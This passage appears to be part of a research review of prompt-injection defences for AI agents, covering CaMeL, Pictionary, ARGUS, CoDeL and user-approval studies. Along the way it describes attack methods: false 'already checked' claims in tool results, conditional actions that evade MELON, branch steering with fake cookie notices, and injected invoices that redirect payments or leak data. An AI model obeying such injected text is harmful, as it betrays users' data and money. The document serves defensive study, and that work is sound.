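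The effect could be large. When GPT-5.4 was warned not to trust the maths answers it was grading, 2% of attacks succeeded if the answer came in the user's message and 63% if it came as a tool result. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to believe tools because tools usually return true information during training. Many of the successful attacks included a false claim that the answer had already passed a check. A model can believe this claim without breaking any rule about whom to obey, because the claim isn't an order.

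More training strengthens the ranking. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions while an automated attacker supplied new examples. The model's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. It also got the top score on an internal OpenAI test of injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks.

Most such training uses text. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, extended it to images with two small Qwen3-VL models. In half of their 7,192 training examples, the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. They typed the requests for one version of each model, drew them as pictures for another, and mixed the two for a third. They then tried a jailbreak that splits a harmful request between a picture and the accompanying text. On the smaller model it succeeded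 in these shares of cases:

| Training | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|
| None, only a safety prompt | 27.0% |
| Pictures without any conflicts | 22.6% |
| Typed requests | 11.2% |
| Requests in pictures | 7.4% |
| Half typed, half in pictures | 5.4% |

Training the model to read instructions in images helped little unless it was also trained to overrule them. This result may not apply to injection, because the user is the attacker in these tests and the system prompt tells the model to treat instructions in images as part of the user's input. Under that rule, an image from a third party would have the user's authority, which a defence against injection should prevent.

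### Defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections with methods they adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The results for five injection defences were:

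| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell its sources apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside content | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

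On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the first two had let through as few as 1% and Meta-SecAlign 2%.

MELON's failure is especially relevant to staged attacks. MELON runs the model a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, so a tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the outside content. An attacker who knew this made the malicious action conditional, so it appeared only in the original run.

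Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and let the automated attacker see the detectors' confidence scores. They tested whether each defence could withstand a determined attacker, and did not measure the resources an attack would need. A defence that fails this test can still stop careless attackers, and the researchers consider detectors useful for this. But a low success rate for fixed attacks does not justify giving an agent access to a bank account.

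### Turning text into a picture

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) accounted for adaptive attacks when they tested a simple defence called Pictionary, which converts untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. The system prompt and the user's messages remain text. Pictionary converts all tool results because the software usually can't tell which ones an attacker controls.

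The idea came from an experiment with harmless instructions. The researchers wrote 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as "answer in French" and "answer in German", and gave six models one instruction as text and the other in a picture. The models almost always followed an instruction given alone, whether it was in text or in a picture. When given both, they followed the text between 2 and 300 times as often as the picture. Zhang and colleagues call this the modality gap.

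The lower figure is for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the higher is for Kimi-K2.6. Each model answered 420 queries, so a ratio of 300 means that Kimi followed the picture in about one answer. One more such answer would have halved the ratio, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction training, which teaches a model to do what people ask, because most of that training uses typed requests. Two tests support this explanation. In the first, they compared four open-weight models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, training raised the success rate of typed injections from 2.4% to 69.0%, but raised the rate for the same injections in pictures only from 0% to 4.8%. The rate rose more for typed injections than for pictured ones in all four models. However, InternVL3.5-38B already followed 50.0% of typed injections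 and 2.4% of pictured ones before instruction training, so it can't explain the whole gap in that model.

In the second test, the researchers fine-tuned three other models to follow harmless instructions drawn as pictures. Injections in pictures then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. This is better evidence for the proposed cause, though extra training on instructions of any kind might explain part of the rise.

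The same result also gives reason to worry about the defence. Developers increasingly want models to operate computers by looking at the screen, and training them to do this may teach them to act on what they see there. Pictionary could then protect a new model less well, even if nobody changed the defence.

### Pictionary under attack

Zhang and colleagues first tried seven fixed attack styles on ten models. Converting text to pictures never made an attack more successful, but some models remained easy to attack. On AgentDojo, the success rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 83.1% to 41.5%.

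They then used two automated attackers that adapted to the pictures, and paid seven experts about $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks. The experts worked only on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The other benchmark, DirectInject, places an injection in a document that the user supplies, and counts any call to the attacker's chosen tool as a success. A case counted against the defence if any of the collected attacks worked:

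| Benchmark | Model | Typed text | Pictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectInject, automated attacks | GPT-5.4 mini | 100% | 17.8% |
| DirectInject, automated attacks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.2% | 10.7% |
| AgentDojo banking, all attacks | GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| AgentDojo banking, all attacks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| AgentDojo banking, all attacks | Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
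| AgentDojo banking, all attacks | GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| AgentDojo banking, all attacks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| AgentDojo banking, all attacks | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 97.8% |

Pictionary greatly improved the two smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic but did almost nothing for their larger ones. The paper lists 45 banking cases for every model, but the percentages for the four models that the experts attacked fit a total of 42. If the total is 42, the count fell from six cases to five for Opus 4.7 and from eight to seven for GPT-5.5, and either drop could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also improved by only one case.

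Haiku's starting figure partly reflects the set-up. Under AgentDojo's default prompt, none of the reported attacks on Haiku succeeded, often because it put off payments with unclear details. Zhang and colleagues therefore told it to act without asking for clarification.

In a smaller comparison on DirectInject, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 3.6% of cases with Pictionary and 32.1% with DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove injections. The researchers had not tailored these attacks to either defence, so the comparison doesn't show which defence would better resist attacks designed to defeat it.

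The main drawback is lower accuracy on work that depends on exact characters. On 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 66% to 56% and Haiku's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi's stayed at 65%. With so few tasks, chance may explain part of the drop, but misreading is also an obvious cause, since one wrong character can spoil an edit to a program. In customer-service conversations, the drop was at most 2.1 points. Pictures also cost more to process, though the total cost at most doubled.

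When the researchers put very long tool results into a single image, Haiku completed 14% of the tasks instead of 90%, largely because Anthropic's interface rejected images that were too tall. Splitting the text over several pages restored its performance.

### Why hostile images can still succeed

Pictionary does not protect against hostile images. A screenshot or scanned PDF is already a picture, so Pictionary has nothing to convert. It would not have changed the cartoon used to steal a GPT-4V conversation or the altered photographs used in Visual Memory Injection.

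The finding that moving an injection into a picture weakens it is compatible with *Repeat-After-Me*, which describes images that hijacked an agent after typed attacks had failed. The modality gap concerns how readily a model obeys the same kind of order as text and as an image, while *Repeat-After-Me* concerns the best result a determined attacker can achieve with an image of their own design.

With Pictionary, the attacker chooses only the words, and the defender draws the picture. Let S(x) be the success rate of an image x against a given model and task, and let r(w) be the plain picture that Pictionary draws from the words w. Then

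$$\max_w S(r(w)) \leq \max_x S(x)$$

The left side is the best an attacker can do through Pictionary, and the right side is the best they can do with any image. Every picture Pictionary draws is also an image the attacker could have supplied, so the right side can never be smaller. It may be much larger, because an attacker who can choose any image can use layouts and pixel patterns that Pictionary would never produce. A developer therefore can't use Pictionary's success rates to estimate the danger from uploaded images.

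Jailbreaks add to the confusion, because pictures often help a user obtain forbidden answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing a harmful request and obeying an instruction are separate behaviours. Both can be weaker for pictures than for text, so a model may be easier to jailbreak with a picture and yet less likely to obey an injection planted in one.

### Steering the model back to the user

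A defence against images that are already hostile has to work after the model receives them. In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built one for images, video and audio. They found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to detect whether the model was following the user's instruction or an injected one, with nearly 100% accuracy in most layers.

ARGUS uses this in three steps. As the model begins its reply, a classifier checks whether the input contains an injected instruction. If it does, ARGUS pushes the model's activity towards following the user. At the end, another classifier checks whether the model is still following the injection, and if so, ARGUS replaces the reply with a refusal.

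The push has to be strong enough to work but no stronger, because too much damages the answer. Let a be the activity in one layer, and let the score w·a + b be positive when the model is following the injection. ARGUS wants the score to be −τ or lower, where τ is a safety margin. After the first word, it subtracts αw from the activity, with

$$\alpha = \max\left(0, \frac{w \cdot a + b + \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\right)$$

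Suppose the score is 6, the margin is 2 and the squared length of w is 4. Then α is 2, and the push lowers the score by 8, to −2. If the score is already −3, α is 0 and ARGUS does not change the activity.

Lu and colleagues tested images and video on Qwen2-VL-7B and audio on Kimi-Audio-7B, both small and now old models. They took questions from public collections and injected an instruction into the picture, video or recording.

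| Input | Defence | Injection followed correctly | User's question answered under attack | User's question answered without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% |
| Image | ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Video | None | 28.2% | 25.4% | 37.6% |
| Video | ARGUS | 0.1% | 37.8% | 37.6% |
| Audio | None | 12.6% | 45.6% | 65.7% |
| Audio | ARGUS | 0.0% | 58.0% | 65.7% |

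ARGUS did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, because it rarely intervened there. Under attack, accuracy was 3.3 points below the clean level for images and 7.7 points below it for audio. ARGUS added only 3 to 6 milliseconds of delay. For images, an editing model that erased the injected text did slightly better, but it took almost 13 seconds per picture, and nearly ten minutes for video.

Simple warnings were unreliable. A general warning in the system prompt cut the success rate of image injections to 10.7% but raised the rate for audio injections from 12.6% to 27.9%. Lu and colleagues suspect that such warnings sometimes draw the model's attention to the injected instruction.

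But the near-zero rates come from an easy test. Every test injection used the same type of opening and asked the model to print random strings, and no attacker adapted to ARGUS. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, the lack of adaptive attacks is a serious gap. ARGUS also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that uses a model only through an API can't add it.

### Signs that an agent should obey

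Some agents need to act on text in images, so ignoring all of it would be the wrong defence for them, even if it worked perfectly. A robot should heed a note that says the paint is wet, even though its user did not write it. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied agents that edit pictures or plan a robot's actions. They showed the agents real signs, such as copyright notices and safety warnings, and misleading ones that tried to change the task or cause harm. The same words can be real or misleading, since a sign telling a car to turn right may lead it around a roadblock or over a cliff.

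An agent that never follows a misleading sign can look safe while ignoring every real one. The researchers counted a sign as followed if the agent's plan moved closer to the sign's aim than to the user's:

| Model | Misleading signs followed | Real signs followed | Misleading, with the defence | Real, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
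| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

A study that measured only attacks would rank undefended GPT-5 first. In a separate test with GPT-4o, a filter that removed all instructions from the picture reduced how often the model followed both misleading and real signs to 0%.

The defence in the table calls the model three times. In the first call, the model lists every instruction in the picture. In the second, it compares them with the user's request and judges whether they are helpful or misleading. In the third, it carries out the task using that judgement. Leaving out either the list or the judgement made the defence much less effective for most models.

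The defence depends heavily on the second call. If that call classifies a sign as helpful, the system hides the user's instruction and acts on the sign alone. An attacker who can pass off a hostile sign as a safety warning would gain more control than without the defence. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that official-sounding signs might exploit this, but they did not test an attacker who designed signs to get misclassified as helpful. The defence was also weak against altered pixels. Attacks made with full access to a Qwen model still succeeded in 56.2% of cases, down from 94.2%, whereas JPEG compression cut their success rate to 3.6%.

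Three calls may also be too slow for a moving car, though the delay would matter less for an assistant that reads invoices and emails.

### Instructions that act later

None of these tests included an instruction that takes effect only when the user sends another message. In AgentDojo's tasks, which are often described as multi-turn, the turns are successive tool calls within a single user request. Lu and colleagues used one user instruction and one injection per test, and Chang and colleagues judged one picture against one request. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, also without a later user message.

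A delay could cause different problems for each defense. Under Pictionary, a hostile hotel guide would remain a picture for the whole chat, which should help, but the model's own summary of the guide would be text. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory, the planted condition was in the summary. Chang and colleagues saw a related failure when a hostile sign regained some of its effect after their first call copied it into text.

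ARGUS's final check tests whether the model is following an injection at the current turn. When a delayed instruction arrives, the model is still following the user, so this check would find nothing wrong. ARGUS's first check might still detect the instruction, but it was trained on injections that demanded immediate action. A guard model that rereads the whole dialogue, such as LLaVAShield, would at least process the old image again, though it was trained on harmful users and replies rather than planted instructions.

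The closest test of delay comes from Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*. They define the delay of a successful attack as

$$\Lambda = t_{\text{dev}} - t_{\text{inj}}$$

Here t_inj is the step at which the agent receives the injection, and t_dev is the step at which it first departs from the user's task. If the injection arrives with the second tool result and the agent first departs from the task at the fifth step, the delay is 3.

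Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 AgentDojo attacks so that the agent would make several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. The attacker's goal and the position of the injection stayed the same. Three existing defences became much weaker:

| Defence | Original attacks | Delayed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 6.2% | 20.8% |
| PIGuard | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| TSGuard | 8.3% | 54.2% |

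The delayed versions also presented the harmful step as a natural part of the work, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the delay from that of the better disguise.

CoDeL, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, trains a model against an automated attacker that keeps changing. In each round, the attacker searches for injections that still succeed, especially ones that take effect late, and the model then trains on them. The model is rewarded both for rejecting the injection and for making progress on the user's task, so it can't score well by refusing everything.

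On the standard AgentDojo attacks, CoDeL cut the success rate against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 43.2% to 83.1%. On AutoDojo, an outside set of attacks that adapt to the defence, the success rate was 8.1%, compared with 18.9% for Meta-SecAlign. These results are better than would be expected from training on a fixed set of attacks, and they fit the view of Nasr and colleagues that training helps only if the attacks evolve along with the model. The preference for late attacks contributed modestly, as the success rate on AgentDojo was 7.0% without it.

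Yang and colleagues also built LatentDojo, a set of 132 delayed attacks sorted by length of delay. PIGuard's failure rate rose from 26.3% to 42.1% as the delay grew, while CoDeL had the lowest rate at every length. This comparison gives CoDeL an advantage, because the same automated attacker produced both the LatentDojo attacks and CoDeL's training data.

The experiments used only text and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and every delay fell within one user request. In the Gemini attacks, by contrast, the planted instruction took effect only after the user replied. The same measure of delay would work for such attacks if researchers counted user messages instead of tool calls and planted the instruction in an image as well as in text.

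## Limiting what an agent may do after reading untrusted content

Because even a well-trained model sometimes obeys an injected instruction, some defences restrict what the agent can do once it has read untrusted content. The best known is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025.

### A plan that the document cannot change

CaMeL uses two language models, following a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and never reads untrusted content. The other, called the quarantined model, reads untrusted content but cannot call tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the planning model turns the user's request into a short program, and ordinary software called an interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs something from an email or a document, the interpreter gets it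 from the quarantined model and stores it in a variable, whose contents the planning model never sees.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an invoice and email the total to Dana, an accountant whose address the user types in.

| Step | What carries it out | What hostile text in the invoice could change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan | The planning model, using only the user's request | Nothing |
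| Open the invoice | The interpreter | Nothing |
| Summarise it and extract the total | The quarantined model | The summary and the total |
| Email the total to Dana | The interpreter, after a check | The number in the message |

An instruction in the invoice to copy an outsider has no effect, because the plan has no step for that. But a fixed plan is not enough if it takes an important value from untrusted data. If the user had asked the agent to send the total to the address on the invoice, an attacker who wrote the invoice would choose the recipient.

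CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A cautious rule for a value y computed from x_1 to x_n is

$$\text{sources}(y) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{n} \text{sources}(x_i), \qquad \text{readers}(y) = \bigcap_{i=1}^{n} \text{readers}(x_i)$$

So y keeps every source of its inputs, and only people who may read all the inputs may read y. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. A policy for email might require that the recipient's address came from the user and that the recipient may read the message. An address taken from the invoice fails the first requirement, so the interpreter blocks the email. If the policy does not list Dana as a permitted reader of invoices, the second requirement also blocks the user's original, harmless request.

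The total could still be wrong. The labels record that the number came from the invoice, but not whether it is correct.

### Security and completed tasks

*SecureClaw* (2026) gives results for CaMeL, run through an adapter, on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). With the paper's own defence, the agent completed 59 tasks, and the attack success rate was higher but still low.

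Much of CaMeL's loss seems to come from the label checks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with the checks on and off:

| Model | Label checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

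The completion rates are uncertain because there were only 16 different tasks, and the attack counts leave out runs that did not finish. Still, the fixed plan alone stopped about 99% of the attacks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, a normal plan for the task never includes the action the attack needs. The label checks stopped the few remaining attacks but lowered the completion rate by about 30 percentage points. They might matter more against an attacker who knows that the agent is about to pay a bill and changes only the account number.

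In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file contained. Labels can't prevent this, because a real payment instruction and a forged one in the same file have the same source.

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose plan can approve particular pieces of untrusted data in advance. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the ordinary tasks. Its defense failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, both when an attacker had replaced a file that specified a payment.

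They also found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking, which its protection depends on. Inserting an untrusted value into text could make the value count as trusted. Secrets could also leak through a step that the program skipped, because CaMeL updates a variable's label only when a step that changes the variable runs.

CaMeL also uses more tokens than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that with GPT-4o it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens on the median AgentDojo task. Some of the work is wasted when a policy blocks the last step of a long plan. CaMeLoT reduces this waste by checking the plan for some kinds of violation before any tool runs.

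### Keeping the label from one turn to the next

In a conversation, the user can change the task with every message. The planning model can write a new plan each time, but it needs information from earlier turns. If the software includes earlier results in the model's input, any hostile text in them reaches the model one turn later.

One remedy is to let the model read everything and label the whole context. FIDES, a design by Microsoft researchers described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), does this in its basic version:

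$$\ell_i = \ell_{i-1} \sqcup \ell(m_i)$$

Here ℓ_i is the context's label after message i, ℓ(m_i) is the label of the new message, and ⊔ combines the restrictions of both. Once an untrusted message arrives, the context stays untrusted for as long as it contains that message. Gemini's restriction lasted only one turn, and this rule is a general way to make such a restriction last.

Like that rule, the label soon restricts the agent too much, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out. Labelling parts of the context separately would help, but the model mixes all the parts when it writes a reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats choosing which parts to track as an open problem.

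Another remedy is to hide the content and keep its label. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give an example in which an agent reads an invoice on Monday and stores its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice.

| Moment | Label kept | Label dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the agent stores the account number | It enters memory marked as untrusted | It enters memory as an ordinary note |
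| Tuesday: the user asks the agent to pay | The planning model gets a description of the stored item, but not its contents | The planning model reads the note, including any hostile instruction stored with it |
| The payment call | The software restores the label and refuses, because the payment tool requires a trusted account number | Nothing marks the number as a stranger's, so the payment goes through |

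SPA would also block payment of a genuine invoice, because the invoice's account number has the same label. The agent could pay the invoice only if the user approved the number or the software matched it with a trusted record.

Girrens and Wang turned AgentDojo's 97 tasks into text-only conversations with two to five user messages each. GPT-5.4-nano did the planning.

| Stored content | Label checks | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
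|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the planning model | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Hidden from it | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Hidden from it | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the content did little harm. Without label checks, the planning model retrieved the right earlier result in 95.4% of the cases where the agent had stored one. The label checks did much more harm, stopping about 45% of the runs. One reason is that SPA applies a single trust requirement to everything a tool receives. If the email tool requires trusted input, SPA will not send a travel plan based on a stranger's hotel guide, even to an address the user typed. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each part of a tool call.

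The attack rates are weak evidence about delayed injections. Only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even with the stored content visible and the checks off, so the labels had little to prevent. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack hardly tests poisoned memory.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens when a label disappears. The researchers connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. It then also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

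On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% when the agents also passed untrusted data through a separate channel that preserved its label. The benchmark therefore seldom triggered the flaw that this channel fixes, which is that untrusted data can lose its label when one agent passes it to another. A chat assistant could have the same flaw if it put its summary of a document into the next turn's instructions.

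### Screens that mix instructions and data

An agent that operates a computer usually looks at a screenshot before each action. The application's buttons and a stranger's comment appear in the same image, so the software can't label the whole image as trusted. Policies on tool calls are also harder to write, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave the planning model no access to the screen. The planning model writes a plan with branches for what might appear on the screen, and a quarantined vision model reports what is there. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

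The paper's main result is that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance while using 1.88 times as many tokens. The 57% is based on 109 tasks that the undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed, and a task counts as a success if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%.

An attacker cannot add a step to such a plan, but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. An advertisement with altered pixels also misled the vision model, even when a second model checked the first model's answer.

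Other designs let the planning model see the screen with untrusted parts covered. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), website owners mark the parts to cover, and a quarantined model answers questions about those parts in restricted forms such as yes or no, a number or a date. *Secure-CUA* (2026) uses handwritten rules for each application.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) presents SA-CUA, a system that hides all content at first and reveals only what its rules identify as trustworthy. A language model drafts the rules from the page's structure with the text removed, so hostile wording cannot influence the draft. On 160 test screens, the rules left no free text from outsiders visible, but they also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted content, depending on the model.

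Some tasks need information from a covered area. For example, a user might want a software package that prints coloured text, but its name appears only in a forum post. SA-CUA first works out an acceptable answer from trusted sources, without looking at the post, and reveals the name in the post only if it matches that answer. An attacker can make the comparison fail, but cannot use it to introduce a different package.

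Seip and colleagues compared the designs on 65 tasks with hostile instructions disguised as necessary steps, and on 36 ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use:

| Planning model | Design | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | No protection | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CaMeL for screens | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% |
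| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No protection | 38.5% | 98.5% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | CaMeL for screens | 0% | 27.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 81.5% | 38.9% |

For Qwen, an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs. SA-CUA was far more useful than CaMeL in this test, but it failed a third to a half of the ordinary tasks that the unprotected agent completed. It used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. It does not track secrets, so an agent could still disclose private information in a public post.

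The case for accepting this drawback depends on how well newer models resist attacks without such limits. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks through Anthropic's computer-use service with its default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 twice emailed a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. Ten attacks are too few to establish that Opus is safe, since a true attack success rate of up to about 26% is compatible with none of the ten succeeding.

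These experiments tested tasks on a screen rather than long chats about an uploaded photograph, but the same separation might help in such chats. If only the quarantined model received the photograph, a model that had never seen it could answer a later question about stocks. But the quarantined model would still have to answer a question about which product in the photograph to buy, and the attacker could influence that answer.

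### Asking the user to confirm

Many designs prompt the user for approval when the software cannot determine whether an action is acceptable. This can work well if the request reveals the problem, such as an unfamiliar recipient, but less well if the problem lies in an earlier step.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

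The researchers asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of approval request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
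| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted 95% interval for its effect runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase. Even with the best request, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

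Real users might do worse than the volunteers, who knew that their job was to judge requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, whereas someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has less reason to read the next one carefully. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people accept familiar consent dialogs out of habit, but their own 20-minute sessions were too short to show how attention declines over weeks of use.

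User reports suggest that this problem occurs in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. These reports do not show how often approval prevented harm, because people rarely report harm that was avoided.

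An attacker who controls the wording of an approval request can mislead even an attentive user, as SafeBreach did with Gemini's voice assistant. To prevent this, Hossain and colleagues' system takes the action, file and recipient from a trusted record instead of the agent's description. The approval covers only the details the user reviewed, so the agent cannot change the recipient afterwards.

### What developers have deployed

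Developers have tried to reduce the number of permission requests, for example with a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can run commands without asking. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these requests in Claude Code by 84%. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot take the same approach. Users might read the remaining requests more carefully. But the 84% figure does not measure how many attacks the sandbox stops, and a sandbox protects only what its settings put out of reach.

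Google announced confirmations and other protections for Gemini in June 2025 but gave no success rates for them. OpenAI's injection results for GPT-6 Astra are for its safeguards combined, so they do not show how much each one contributes.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that many approval requests in products show only the raw command, and that ChatGPT Actions asks whether to allow an action without giving any context. The paper describes only one approach, risk-adaptive screening, as claiming both few interruptions and strong security. This approach adjusts the checks to the danger of each action. As of May 2026, the paper had found no product that used it.
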